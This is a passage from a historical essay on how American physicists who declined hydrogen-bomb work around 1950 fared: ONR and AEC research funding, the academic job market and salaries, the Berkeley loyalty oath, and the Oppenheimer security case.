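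The professor could then buy equipment and take on students. Outside nuclear physics, where the machines were large, the average project spent about $20,000 a year, and about half the projects had less than $15,000. ONR encouraged the professor to publish his results in the ordinary journals. Piore thought people who wanted to classify basic research were acting from "ignorance, fear, and lack of confidence". If the researcher or the Navy thought part of a project should be secret, ONR discussed with the university whether to continue that part on campus under security rules or move it to a commercial or naval laboratory.

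Piore reported that the division was supporting about 500 projects, with some 1,800 senior investigators and 2,000 graduates, at a cost of about $20 million a year. Only three of its university projects were classified. In the year to June 1948, nuclear physics received 30 per cent of the division's money and other physics 15 per cent, which suggests roughly $9 million a year for physics. About 40 per cent of the projects were at smaller institutions, which had joined later because they had been busy teaching veterans.

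Piore was describing his own programme in a magazine read by the physicists it depended on, so he had every reason to stress its freedom. Still, his readers could easily have checked his claim that few projects were secret against what they saw in their own departments. The programme kept its character as it grew. Late in 1950, after the Korean War had begun, the head of ONR wrote to the *Washington Post* that it was running more than 1,200 research contracts in over 200 university and industrial laboratories. *Basic research in the Office of Naval Research* (Gray, 1951) quotes him as saying that about 90 per cent were for basic research "with no 'applied' strings attached".

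### The Atomic Energy Commission's programme

The AEC ran a similar system for research connected with atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 directed it to support research at private and public institutions and to encourage independent work. Its Research Division ran this programme separately from weapons development and production, and defended its own budget. The division's director, Thomas Johnson, described the programme to the American Physical Society in April 1953. *The AEC's Physics Research*, the version of his talk published that August, gives the fullest contemporary account of what the agency paid for.

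As at ONR, the physicist usually proposed the project. The head of the physics branch usually sent the proposal to three or four other physicists, who reviewed it without pay. The Washington staff decided whether to fund it, and an AEC field office drew up a contract, usually for a lump sum covering the agency's share of the costs. The university normally contributed some salaries, overhead and buildings. Few universities could contribute much to something as expensive as a large cyclotron, so the AEC paid nearly the whole cost.

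By 1953 more than 900 scientists and graduate students were doing physics under this programme in universities and other outside laboratories. The AEC had 63 such projects at 41 institutions, and ONR administered another 38 projects in nuclear physics that the two agencies financed together. Johnson gave the annual spending as:

- about $8.2 million on mesons, which are short-lived particles that physicists could make in high-energy collisions or find in cosmic rays, the particles that reach Earth from space;
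- about $7.8 million on other nuclear physics;
- about $1.5 million on everything else, including theory and work at very low temperatures.

These totals are larger than what the universities received. They include some Navy money and the AEC's national laboratories, large research centres such as Brookhaven on Long Island. About 60 per cent of the money for nuclear physics went to universities. Johnson estimated that university laboratories had two-thirds of the people in the basic physics programme but cost about as much as the remaining third in the national laboratories. University research was cheaper partly because students earned little and the contracts usually covered only part of professors' pay.

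Much of the money went to machines. Johnson counted 87 accelerators and 11 research reactors in studies that the AEC supported. Fifteen of the accelerators were powerful enough for meson research, and eleven universities besides Berkeley had one of these, among them Columbia, Chicago, Cornell, Purdue and Stanford. He said the agencies had built some of the largest machines without expecting any practical reward. At the meeting where he spoke, the AEC had supported 94 of the 123 papers on cosmic rays, mesons, neutrons and nuclear reactions.

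Howard McMillen, a physicist at NSF, made a separate estimate that is easier to interpret, because he counted only university and college physics departments and left out secret research. In the year to June 1953 the federal government gave them $17.1 million for basic research, he found, with a margin of error of five or ten per cent. McMillen, in *Government Support of Basic Research in University Physics Departments 1952-53* (1954), divides the total as follows (the dollar amounts are worked out from his percentages):

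| Source | Share | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| AEC | 55% | $9.4 million |
| ONR | 27% | $4.6 million |
| Air Force | 7% | $1.2 million |
| Army | 4% | $0.7 million |
| Other federal agencies | 7% | $1.2 million |

Physicists at leading universities received much more funding than others. The 17 departments that awarded the most PhDs received $12.3 million, or about $720,000 each. Departments that awarded three or fewer PhDs a year and colleges that awarded none shared $1.2 million. Accelerators account for much of this gap, as the largest departments' share falls from 72 per cent to 54 per cent when the large accelerator programmes are excluded.

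### What a Cornell professor could get without a clearance

According to Johnson's survey, in 1953 the agencies were supporting Cornell's synchrotron (a ring-shaped accelerator), a cosmic-ray project, and work in theoretical physics. Suppose an experimental physicist there wanted to study how mesons are produced and had never applied for a security clearance.

Cornell already had a synchrotron, the most expensive item the physicist needed. The programme spent $7.4 million a year on research with the 15 meson machines, an average of about $490,000 each. Cornell's share was probably below average, because Berkeley and Brookhaven had much larger machines, but it would still have been many times the $20,000 of an ordinary ONR project. The physicist could hire graduate students on the contract and continue to draw most of his salary from the university. Johnson listed an increase in the energy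 of Cornell's synchrotron among the improvements under way.

A colleague who studied cosmic rays would have needed less money. The agencies spent about $0.8 million a year on cosmic-ray research at some 19 institutions, or around $42,000 each. A theorist needed even less. If no machine at Cornell was suitable, a professor could ask for time at Brookhaven. Nine universities had founded a corporation to run the laboratory as a centre for unclassified research, and they limited its permanent staff so that visitors and their students could use the equipment.

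The Cornell professor could not see secret weapons data, but he did not need it to study mesons. As Kevles points out, the more energetic the processes physicists studied, the less those processes had to do with nuclear weapons. Someone who wanted to study matter at the temperatures inside a nuclear explosion would have been worse off, because the weapons laboratories had the best data and the strongest reason to calculate how such matter behaves.

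The agencies paid for Robert Wilson's accelerators at Cornell even though he had given up weapons work. An experimental particle physicist in a department like Cornell's therefore gave up very little in research resources by declining weapons work, and taking it might well have cut him off from good equipment.

### Why agencies with military aims paid for open research

The agencies mainly wanted trained people, so a professor who refused weapons work could still be training students who would do it. Piore wrote that the wartime draft had deprived the country of one or two generations of graduate students, and the Navy needed technical staff. Johnson called university research essentially "the only regenerative force" in the atomic energy project. About 600 graduate students worked on AEC contracts or on joint contracts with ONR. Johnson estimated that 45 per cent of new PhDs in nuclear physics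 went to work for the AEC or its contractors outside the Research Division, 20 per cent joined a national laboratory and 10 per cent stayed on in AEC-supported university research.

The AEC sometimes planned its machines around the supply of physicists. *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser, 2020) quotes an AEC memo of July 1951 that calculated how many accelerators the country needed from the number of physicists who wanted to use them. If there were N such physicists and an effective team had five, the AEC should build N/5 accelerators, or two a year for as long as the international situation stayed roughly the same. In 1948 the General Advisory Committee had advised that science required only one accelerator in the billion-volt range, but the AEC built two because it did not want to damage physicists' "morale".

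The Navy also wanted to maintain wartime contacts between officers and scientists and to stay informed about new work. The AEC's staff often asked university physicists which projects to favour or which of several methods to try. These relationships were useful even if the physicist had no wish to design weapons.

The agencies also paid for physics because they wanted the knowledge. Johnson compared basic nuclear physics to an aerial map for someone building a road through Alaska, who needs to know whether there is a better route over the next ridge. He argued that officials would spoil research if they directed it too closely, because the more precisely they defined its practical purpose, the less reason a scientist would have to do it. The agencies could not tell which results would matter, and Kevles describes high-energy physics as a kind of insurance policy. If the work produced something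 important for national security, the United States would have it before the Soviet Union. The accelerators also brought national prestige.

These reasons help explain why the agencies tolerated refusals. They were paying for a large supply of physicists and first access to their discoveries, and they got both from a department where several senior people declined weapons work. Requiring weapons work in every contract would have driven away some of the best teachers.

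### Did military money make physicists dependent?

The most influential objection to this picture is the historian Paul Forman's 1987 article *Behind Quantum Electronics*, which measured the growth of American physics between the eve of the war and the early 1950s. Kaiser (2020) reports that funding for basic physics grew by a factor of 25 in about 15 years. The sources of the money narrowed at the same time. The military services and the AEC together provided 96 per cent of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954, even though NSF had opened in between.

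People often quote the 96 per cent without its base, which Kaiser describes as the funds for academic physics research. That base probably leaves out much of what universities spent themselves, because Johnson says that they usually paid some salaries and overhead on AEC projects. In McMillen's figures, which cover only federal money for unclassified research, the military services and the AEC provided 93 per cent in 1952–53, which is close enough to support Forman's main finding.

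The military share also depends heavily on whether the AEC is counted as military. It was legally a civilian agency, and without it the military share in McMillen's table falls to 38 per cent. But Forman had good reason to include it. Kevles, who disagrees with him on other points, also describes the AEC's research as overwhelmingly concerned with the military uses of atomic energy.

Forman also claimed, more controversially, that this money changed the science. He wrote that physicists "pretended a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely had", while their sponsors valued it only as an instrument. According to an essay in the online magazine Berfrois, historians still argue sharply about what Forman called the "distorting" effects of military funding.

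There is evidence that the agencies could steer research. ONR considered the Navy's needs when it judged proposals. Johnson admitted that the AEC had been willing to pay a larger share of the costs of research that bore directly on its practical aims. A university with little money of its own would have found such projects easier to afford. Johnson was still arguing for an end to this distinction in 1953. In McMillen's survey, nuclear physics received 64 per cent of the federal money for physics departments, against 10 per cent for the physics of solids and 1 per cent for low-temperature physics.

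It is harder to show that physicists would have chosen differently. McMillen presumed that the division between fields reflected what physicists wanted to study, but they also choose fields partly by where the money is. Galison's evidence from Harvard helps because it predates ONR. In December 1944 Kemble was already calling nuclear physics "the most spectacular field in physics today" and asking for more of it. But he was writing during a war that had made the subject important, and he justified the expansion partly by national safety. Military money also paid for some research with no obvious military use. Harvard's contract with the three armed services supported the work in which Edward Purcell detected hydrogen in space.

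Kevles gave a more favourable account in *Cold war and hot physics* (1990). He agreed that defence agencies were the main patrons of civilian science from 1945 to 1957, but argued that physics flourished under them. Particle physics grew alongside fields with direct military uses, such as microelectronics, and physics became more diverse as it became part of the national security system. In his 1995 essay he added that the agencies gave great weight to scientists' judgement about what was worth studying, and that the system worked without overt political control. Kaiser criticises Forman's argument on other grounds, calling it "dollar determinism" because it does not explain how a sponsor's money would affect the content of a physicist's ideas.

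Forman and Kevles mainly asked who shaped the direction of physics, but a physicist deciding whether to refuse bomb work in 1950 was more concerned with whether his research money depended on his answer. Kevles is the better guide to that. Under the procedures that Piore and Johnson describe, other scientists judged a proposal on its merits and on the ability of the people involved, and willingness to work on weapons was not among the criteria. Wilson continued to receive support, which is consistent with this. But Piore and Johnson were officials describing rules they ran themselves, and nobody has compared the contracts of physicists who refused with those of physicists who accepted. If a programme officer marked down a refuser, there might be no record of it.

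Forman's figures matter more for a physicist who objected to military money as well as to weapons. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, could work without that money, but an experimental nuclear physicist with the same principles had almost no alternative. Federal agencies other than the AEC and the armed services gave the country's physics departments about $1.2 million in total in 1952–53, roughly enough to run two or three of the meson machines for a year. A physicist could refuse to build the bomb and still have a career in large-scale physics, but generally not without taking money from the agencies that wanted the bomb.

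Accounts from the time can obscure the difference between weapons work and other government-funded research. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, joked that after six months of freedom the scientists' feet had begun to itch, and that almost all of them had come back to "government research" because it was so exciting. A history of the period reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group, objects that only a minority were completely free to choose. Both statements may be true, but neither is much evidence about weapons work, since "government research" could mean designing a bomb or measuring cosmic rays on a Navy contract. Phelps and Pollard (1956) similarly wrote in *Physics, physicists, and security* that a high proportion of American physicists' working hours had been related to national security "in one way or another".

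Physicists still depended on the agencies' belief that open research was worth funding, which weakened during the Vietnam War. In 1969 Senator Mike Mansfield secured a rule that barred the Pentagon from paying for research without a direct relation to a specific military purpose. Congress dropped the rule a year later, but Kevles writes that the Pentagon continued to heed it. *Retreating from Science*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, finds that Defense Department funding for university research fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s. Young scientists who had this funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry. By then, the physicists who had declined to work on the hydrogen bomb in 1950 had received two decades of support.

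## Why could a university post compete with a weapons laboratory?

Physicists who turned down weapons laboratories such as Los Alamos needed a job, a tolerable salary and work that their colleagues respected, as well as research contracts.

### More jobs than physicists

After the war, American universities trained physicists far faster than ever before. Kaiser (2012), in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, calculates that the annual number of physics PhDs doubled every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951. At the pace of the 1930s, doubling would have taken 18 years. Part of the rise was recovery, because the war had emptied the graduate schools, but the smaller increase from prewar levels was still large. Seltzer and Cain (1953), in *Employment Outlook for Physicists*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics bulletin, count 148 doctorates in 1940 and 399 in 1950, and estimate 525 for 1952.

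Demand for physicists grew even faster than their numbers. In October 1951 the American Institute of Physics ran a placement service at its anniversary meeting in Chicago, where about 130 physicists expressed an interest in moving. Physics Today's *Scientific Manpower* (1951) reports that the jobs on the service's register outnumbered the available physicists by almost four to one, which implies around 500 vacancies. Kaiser finds that employers outnumbered student applicants at the service throughout the 1950s and into the mid-1960s, so a physicist who declined weapons work in 1950 had more than fifteen years of a job market in his favor. By 1968 there were nearly four young physicists for each advertised job, and in 1971 there were 1,053 applicants for 53 jobs.

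The four-to-one figure covers companies and government laboratories as well as universities, so it does not show that professorships were plentiful. Seltzer and Cain attributed the shortage of physicists in 1953 mainly to the defence programme, so the rearmament some physicists disliked also improved their bargaining position. Student numbers fell by about 15 per cent between 1949 and 1951 as the veterans graduated. Seltzer and Cain expected the number of physicists in education to stay level for a few years, with openings coming from deaths, retirements and people moving to other work. A new PhD in 1951 could therefore be nearly certain of a job, but not of one at Harvard or Cornell. Physicists had more places to try over the decade, as the number of institutions awarding physics doctorates rose from 52 in 1950 to 78 in 1960.

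Students had some protection too. In 1951 nearly half of the country's 4,971 physics graduate students held teaching or research assistantships. Until at least mid-1953, all qualified graduate students could also defer military service. Turning down Wheeler or Teller therefore did not put a student at risk of being sent to Korea, at least until he finished his degree.

Physicists who were not white men faced a much less welcoming job market. In a lecture on the period, Kaiser describes a 1954 letter in which a Harvard professor recommended a student for a job at a national laboratory. The student had been born in Honolulu to Japanese parents, and the professor felt he had to stress that the student had served in the American forces. Notes on possible recruits to Berkeley's faculty in 1950 dwelt on whether candidates looked Jewish. The Naval Academy advertised for an instructor who had to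 be white, male and an American citizen. Women's share of undergraduate physics degrees fell from about a sixth in the 1930s to about 4 per cent after the war. The abundance of jobs is therefore weak evidence of what these people could have expected after turning down an offer.

### What a university salary cost

In 1951 the National Scientific Register, a unit of the US Office of Education, surveyed about 6,600 physicists, most of them members of the American Institute of Physics or its affiliated societies. Sharp and Wood's *Earnings of Physicists, 1951* analyses the total professional income that 4,875 of them reported, including consulting fees, summer teaching and royalties. The table gives medians for physicists with PhDs, and its last two columns, calculated from those medians, show how much less a university physicist earned than one in government or industry.

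| Age | University | Government | Industry | Gap with government | Gap with industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | $6,400 | $8,000 | $8,000 | 20% | 20% |
| 30–34 | $5,800 | $6,700 | $6,900 | 13% | 16% |
| 35–39 | $6,600 | $8,300 | $8,600 | 20% | 23% |
| 40–44 | $7,700 | $8,100 | $9,300 | 5% | 17% |
| 45–49 | $7,300 | $9,300 | $11,100 | 22% | 34% |
| 50–54 | $7,500 | $8,600 | $12,200 | 13% | 39% |

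The typical gap of $1,600 a year is roughly $20,000 at today's prices. It was noticeable, but a professor could live with it.

The table has no column for pay at weapons laboratories. Los Alamos staff worked for the University of California, and the AEC itself employed few physicists, so government pay is only the nearest substitute. It probably makes the gap with university pay look too large because, as Sharp and Wood explain, the federal physicists who belonged to the Institute tended to hold senior, better-paid posts. A separate count by the Civil Service Commission put the average salary of all federal physicists, with or without doctorates, at $5,300. The university figures include outside earnings, among them any fees from consulting for weapons laboratories. Professors had outside earnings more often than government staff, so a professor who lived on his salary alone was further behind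 than the table suggests.

Older physicists made the large sacrifice when they chose universities over industry. Everyone who chose an academic career made it, whatever he thought of the hydrogen bomb, and most of the theorists Los Alamos wanted in 1950 had done so years before.

Los Alamos also had to make up for its poor living conditions. *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a chapter of a dissertation on the hydrogen bomb project, draws on an earlier history to describe the town in July 1947. Most of its 7,000 inhabitants lived in temporary wartime buildings, and it had few paved streets, no sidewalks and almost no private telephones. In February 1948 the head of the theoretical division asked for more staff to run calculations, but Bradbury hesitated because he had nowhere to house them. He suggested using the ENIAC, an early electronic computer, instead. After Truman's announcement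 in 1950, the laboratory lengthened its working week from 40 to 48 hours.

Employers elsewhere also competed on domestic comforts. Kaiser found that employers who advertised jobs in *Physics Today* in those years mostly promised a pleasant suburban life for the physicist's family, and wrote less about equipment or interesting problems.

Government advisers knew that Los Alamos needed more than weapons work to attract scientists. *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms* quotes Oppenheimer's suggestion to the General Advisory Committee in February 1947 that "a really brave reactor program" would bring in new scientists. He thought it might be wise not to push the Super there. He was then considering what would attract scientists, and the committee had not yet recorded any moral objection to the weapon.

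### The Berkeley loyalty oath as a test of the job market

A political dispute at the University of California forced several physicists to move. In the spring of 1949 the university's president, Robert Sproul, proposed that all employees swear they were not members of the Communist Party, and the regents, who governed the university, adopted the oath. After a year of argument, they voted on 23 June 1950 to dismiss 157 employees. *Panofsky Agonistes* (Jackson 2008) puts the final number of dismissed faculty at 31. A committee of the Academic Senate, reporting in February 1951, counted 26 faculty members ejected and 37 who resigned in protest, according to UCLA's student newspaper, the Daily Bruin (1998).

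The loyalty oath forced physicists at one of the country's strongest departments to find work elsewhere, some of them with a reputation for political trouble, though it had nothing to do with whether a professor would design weapons. Jackson lists six departures from the Berkeley physics department, including all four of its theorists, and adds Jack Steinberger, who was at Ernest Lawrence's Radiation Laboratory next to the campus.

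| Physicist | Post at Berkeley | Departure | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Chew | Assistant professor | Resigned, June 1950 | University of Illinois, 1950 |
| Howard Wilcox | Instructor | Resigned, June 1950 | Naval Ordnance Test Station, California, 1950 |
| Harold Lewis | Assistant professor | Fired, 1950 | Institute for Advanced Study, 1950, then Bell Laboratories |
| Gian Carlo Wick | Professor | Fired, 1950 | Carnegie Institute of Technology, 1951 |
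| Jack Steinberger | Assistant to Wick, one-year post | Left, 1950 | Columbia, 1950 |
| Wolfgang Panofsky | Associate professor | Resigned, June 1951 | Stanford, as full professor, 1951 |
| Robert Serber | Professor | Resigned, 1951 | Columbia, 1951 |

All seven had new posts within about a year, and most went to well-known institutions. Serber, however, signed the oath, and the historian Robert Crease, in a letter to Physics Today (2009), attributes his departure mainly to a rift between Lawrence and Oppenheimer. Steinberger's appointment was only for a year, though Jackson thinks the oath surely played some part in his leaving. Objecting to the oath did not necessarily mean objecting to weapons, since Wilcox went to the Navy's test station, which developed rockets and missiles.

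Wick had the hardest time finding a post. Howard Greyber, then a graduate student at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled in another letter to Physics Today that the head of physics there told him he had hired Wick. Months later the trustees overruled the appointment because they did not want anyone who had refused to sign at Berkeley. Political suspicion could block an appointment even at a private university on the other side of the country, but Wick was an established theorist, and Carnegie Tech hired him in 1951.

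Panofsky had the most choice. He was 31 and had signed the oath, but he decided to leave because of how the regents treated those who refused. Rival universities had pursued him since the start of his career. In the autumn of 1945 eight Berkeley physicists agreed to hire him, and because an eastern institution had made him an attractive offer, someone telephoned him and settled the matter within fifteen minutes. Columbia and Harvard approached him in the spring of 1950, before he had decided to go. By November he had turned down Harvard, Rochester, Columbia and Birmingham for a full professorship at Stanford, which was building a linear accelerator for high-energy electrons. His mentor, Luis Alvarez, told him he would "fade away" there. He later founded the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, where physicists did work that won three Nobel prizes.

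In July 1950 Panofsky wrote home that he had declined the eastern jobs mainly because he was too involved with his experiments, which had already produced five articles that year in the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal. His mother replied that physicists were bound to their machines like Ixion, whom Zeus tied to a wheel in Greek myth. She thought them greater cowards than the humanists, and pointed to the art historian Walter Horn, who had refused to sign although he would not easily find another job. An experimenter's chances of moving therefore depended on who else had or was building a suitable accelerator. Panofsky found one at Stanford but still expected to be considerably less productive for a while.

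The oath also applied at Los Alamos, since the university ran it. Kenneth Ford remembered only two people out of some 3,000 who declined to sign, himself and John Manley, a senior physicist. Bradbury told Ford that he sympathised but would have to dismiss him. Ford, who was 24 and had come to work with Wheeler, then signed. Manley left to head the physics department at the University of Washington, and for decades Ford admired him for it. In the 1990s Manley's widow told Ford that her husband had already accepted the Washington job and did not have to sign. Manley may well have objected sincerely, but the two men acted differently at least partly because Manley had another job to go to.

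These cases overstate how easily an average physicist could move, because Berkeley had hired these people for their exceptional promise and several had influential friends. The cases are a fair guide to the prospects of the theorists on Bradbury's list, who were at least as well known, but a poor guide to those of an instructor at a small college.

### Mesons, open journals and reputation

Physicists make their names by publishing results that other physicists can check and build on, and university research in the late 1940s offered unusual chances to do so. In 1947 physicists at Bristol found the pion, a meson that theorists connected with the force holding nuclei together, while studying cosmic-ray tracks. A year later Berkeley's large cyclotron was producing pions artificially, so experimenters could study them in quantity. By the early 1950s, according to Kaiser, physicists joked that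 somebody discovered a new particle every month.

Theorists had an equally attractive subject in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and electrons interact. Before the war, physicists who tried to make precise calculations with it got infinite answers. In 1947 Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford at Columbia measured a small difference between two energy levels of hydrogen that were equal according to the existing theory. Bethe estimated the difference within weeks. Schwinger, Feynman and the Japanese physicist Sin-Itiro Tomonaga then found general methods for getting finite answers, and these matched the measurements very closely. Schwinger and Feynman were around thirty, and the work made them well known among physicists.

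A physicist at Los Alamos could do clever work that almost nobody knew about. In January 1950 a young physicist, Harris Mayer, wrote up Teller's classified lectures on the Super in a report he called the "Daddy Pocketbook". Only people with clearances could read it, so a university could not have judged it when appointing a professor, nor could a rival theorist have corrected it. The bibliography of a dissertation still marked the report secret in the late 1990s.

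Some senior physicists had chosen to study mesons well before they argued about the hydrogen bomb. In *Hans Bethe*, an American Institute of Physics interview, Bethe recalled that he and his colleague Robert Bacher certainly wanted to make mesons, and that he thought talk of a high-energy accelerator for Cornell had begun at Los Alamos. He was planning his return to university physics about four years before he objected to the hydrogen bomb, so the appeal of the research cannot have been merely an excuse he found later.

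Teller recognized that weapons laboratories had to compete with other research for physicists. In March 1950 he published "Back to the Laboratories" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by Manhattan Project veterans. He complained that the scientific community had been on "a honeymoon with mesons" and announced that the holiday was over. He argued that the American people and their representatives should decide whether to build and use a hydrogen bomb, while scientists should find out how to make one. That argument answered colleagues with moral objections, but the honeymoon remark was aimed at physicists who were simply enjoying their research elsewhere.

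### The icy reception of 1950

Teller toured several universities in the late winter and spring of 1950 to recruit for Los Alamos. In April he told the staff of the congressional atomic energy committee that he was "shocked at the icyness" of his younger colleagues. According to *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, many of them did not want to worry about secrecy, loyalty programmes, clearances, the FBI and politicians. Some were concerned about the morality of the hydrogen bomb. Teller also reported that scientists had lost respect for the Atomic Energy Commission and the committee. He telegraphed his protégé Frederic de Hoffmann in Paris that he had little hope of getting any "prominent names" and asked him to come back.

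These reasons may not be listed in order of importance. They reached the record at third hand, written down by a committee staff member, Hal Bergman, from what Teller told him. Teller had little to gain by telling the committee that its own standing had fallen, so the complaints about politics are more believable. But the list probably understates moral objections, because a young physicist talking to one of the bomb's chief advocates might have found it easier to complain about the FBI than to call the weapon immoral.

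John Manley gave Bergman a different emphasis a few weeks later. He thought good people would stay away as long as secrecy kept them from learning how far the project had got. He also said many felt a "moral repugnance" to weapons of mass destruction unless they were convinced that national defence required them, in which case they would do the work. In his account, secrecy reinforced this reluctance, because physicists who could not see the evidence could not judge whether the bomb was necessary.

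In his March complaint, Bradbury blamed the coolness of Oppenheimer and other senior men. Their attitude could spread without anyone giving an order, because a young theorist depended on senior physicists for recommendations, his next fellowship and a sense of which problems mattered.

Senior physicists also drew younger ones into the project. Ford went to Los Alamos because Wheeler did, and de Hoffmann returned from Paris later in 1950. The juniors who joined often had a mentor already there, which suggests that a student's choice depended partly on whose student he was. Panofsky is an exception. Lawrence and Alvarez, his patrons at Berkeley, were leading advocates of the bomb, and he had helped to design an accelerator meant to lead to a source of tritium for weapons, but he left over the oath. That July he wrote to his parents that pure physics was "still fun and exciting but clearly not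 what is needed", and wished he could think of some clever defensive physics. Bradbury was inferring the effect of his colleagues' attitudes, and did not report that any particular young physicist had refused because of them.

The timing of the refusals helps to distinguish the motives behind them. Between 1946 and 1949 few scientists were protesting against the Super, yet Los Alamos was short of theorists. Fatigue after the war, poor housing, the appeal of university research and the laboratory's decision to concentrate on fission bombs must explain most of the shortage. In early 1950 open moral opposition peaked and recruiting was especially difficult, so conscience probably mattered more then, particularly among senior people such as Bethe. The Korean War removed part of the objection, and Bethe and some others agreed to help.

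Recruiting did not become much easier after that, as it should have if conscience had been the main obstacle. By the account already described, Wheeler's appeal to 120 theorists in 1951 brought him one acceptance. In December 1951, when there was a workable design and American troops were fighting in Korea, Teller told the General Advisory Committee that his recruiting had still fallen short because physicists had little interest in hydrogen weapons. The most likely explanation is that most of the established theorists preferred other work and disliked the conditions attached to secret work. A smaller number refused on principle, and the job market let them do so without a serious sacrifice.

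## When did refusing or opposing the bomb carry a price?

Between 1948 and 1954, some American physicists lost jobs, clearances or permission to travel. One of them, Oppenheimer, had to answer a formal charge that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. These cases are the strongest evidence that declining weapons work could damage a physicist's career, although few of them involved anyone who had declined it.

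### The charge against Oppenheimer

By 1953 the bomb's supporters were blaming its critics for delay. Staff of the congressional atomic energy committee under William Borden had written a history of the project, which Wellerstein calls a bureaucratic weapon aimed at their political enemies. Borden left the committee and in November wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The AEC's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, suspended Oppenheimer's clearance on 23 December.

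Nichols (1953), in *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer*, listed the charges. Most concerned Communist friends, relatives and causes in the 1930s and 1940s, and Oppenheimer's delay in reporting a wartime approach made on behalf of the Soviet Union through his friend Haakon Chevalier. The last charge was that Oppenheimer had kept opposing the hydrogen bomb after Truman decided to develop it, and had sent the General Advisory Committee's reports to senior staff at Los Alamos to turn them against it. Nichols also alleged that Oppenheimer had been "instrumental in persuading other outstanding scientists not to work on" the project, and that the opposition he led had definitely slowed it down. Nichols came closest to charging a personal refusal when he wrote that Oppenheimer had declined "to cooperate fully", but his main complaint about the hydrogen bomb was Oppenheimer's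 influence on other people.

Oppenheimer could have given up his clearance quietly. In *Robert Oppenheimer's Letter Replying to Charges Against Him* (1954), he wrote that he did not want to remain an adviser if nobody needed his advice, but could not accept that he was unfit for public service. A three-man board heard the case from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Of the 40 witnesses, 28 strongly supported him, according to *Those Who Believed in Oppenheimer* (Jaeggli, 2023), an article published by Los Alamos. Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, testified that Oppenheimer had neither hindered the hydrogen bomb nor recruited people to work on it.

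Two of the three board members recommended against Oppenheimer. They found him loyal and unusually discreet, but faulted him for not giving the bomb "enthusiastic support". Time's *The Atom* quotes their concern that he had used his influence on matters where his convictions "were not necessarily a reflection of technical judgment". The third member, the chemist Ward Evans, wrote that Oppenheimer had not hindered the bomb's development.

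The board's complaint about enthusiasm alarmed other physicists more than the old associations did, because it could apply to any of them. The council of the American Physical Society protested in a statement issued by its president, Hans Bethe, and printed in Physics Today in July. The council noted that the board had cleared Oppenheimer of every specific charge about the hydrogen bomb and then reprimanded him for his attitude. It argued that an adviser who feared such treatment might give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid".

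On 29 June 1954, four of the five commissioners voted to deny Oppenheimer clearance (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954). The majority based its decision on defects of character and on his associations. It listed six false or contradictory statements, beginning with a story about the Chevalier approach that he told an Army security officer in 1943 and later admitted inventing. The majority said it gave no weight to his opinions in the 1949 debate over the hydrogen bomb, which he had been entitled to hold. Thomas Murray, who voted with the majority, wrote in a separate opinion published by the Commission that sincere moral opposition to government policy "need not make a man a security risk".

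Officially, then, Oppenheimer lost his clearance for reasons unrelated to the bomb. The fifth commissioner, the physicist Henry Smyth, gave grounds for doubting this. In *Dissenting Opinion of Henry De Wolf Smyth*, Smyth (1954) called the hydrogen bomb allegations the most important in Nichols's letter and found that the evidence did not support them "in any way". He also pointed out that responsible officials had known about Oppenheimer's old associations for years and had never concluded that he was unfit to serve. The government had tolerated these associations since 1943 and treated them as grounds for exclusion only after he had made enemies over the bomb.

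Opposing the hydrogen bomb, however, was not enough by itself to end a physicist's role as a government adviser. Eight members of the General Advisory Committee, including Oppenheimer, advised against developing it in October 1949, and the government went on using the others. When Truman set up a Science Advisory Committee in the Office of Defense Mobilization in 1951, its first chairman was Oliver Buckley, the president of Bell Laboratories and one of the eight. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Academy in the Fifties*, Lee DuBridge followed him from 1952 to 1956 and I. I. Rabi from 1956 to 1957. All three had opposed the hydrogen bomb, but none had Oppenheimer's Communist connections. Oppenheimer's fall probably required both his opposition and those connections.

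Oppenheimer's material losses were small. His consulting contract with the AEC was due to expire the day after the commissioners ruled, and *Time* reported that the board's majority had remarked that the government could have stopped consulting him. He remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study. William Thomas, in the American Institute of Physics' *History Newsletter* (2025), judges that this post was never at risk and calls the stakes of the episode relatively low. Oppenheimer did lose his influence on policy, which had mattered a great deal to him, and his privacy. Smyth wrote that for much of eleven years officials had watched Oppenheimer's movements and checked his mail and telephone calls.

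Among physicists, Edward Teller's reputation suffered most, because he had testified that it would be wiser not to grant Oppenheimer clearance. Many former colleagues shunned him. At the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, Fred Ribe, a physicist three years past his doctorate, organised a petition against the board's recommendation. It was signed by 493 others, including more than 80 per cent of the Theoretical Division, and the signers depended on clearances from the agency they were criticising. Ribe later led the laboratory's controlled fusion research division and became a professor at the University of Washington.

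In December 2022 the Department of Energy, which had inherited the AEC's functions, vacated the 1954 decision. It found that the AEC had broken its own rules in ways that affected the fairness of the proceeding. The department did not rule on the merits of the case, as the online account *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* points out.

### Conant and the Academy presidency

James Conant also opposed the hydrogen bomb, and may have lost the presidency of the National Academy of Sciences, the country's leading honorary society of scientists, as a result. The academy's nominating committee chose him in 1950, and members normally elected the nominee without a contest. At the annual business meeting, however, members of the Chemistry Section proposed the biophysicist Detlev Bronk instead. Vannevar Bush telephoned Conant to look for a solution, and Conant withdrew because he did not want to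 run against a friend.

In *James Bryant Conant*, a memoir published by the Academy, Bartlett (1983) attributes the revolt to the view of many members, led by the chemists, that the Academy needed a full-time president and that the president of Harvard could not be one. His explanation does not mention the bomb, but Galison and Bernstein report that, by some accounts, Conant may have lost the post because of his stand on it.

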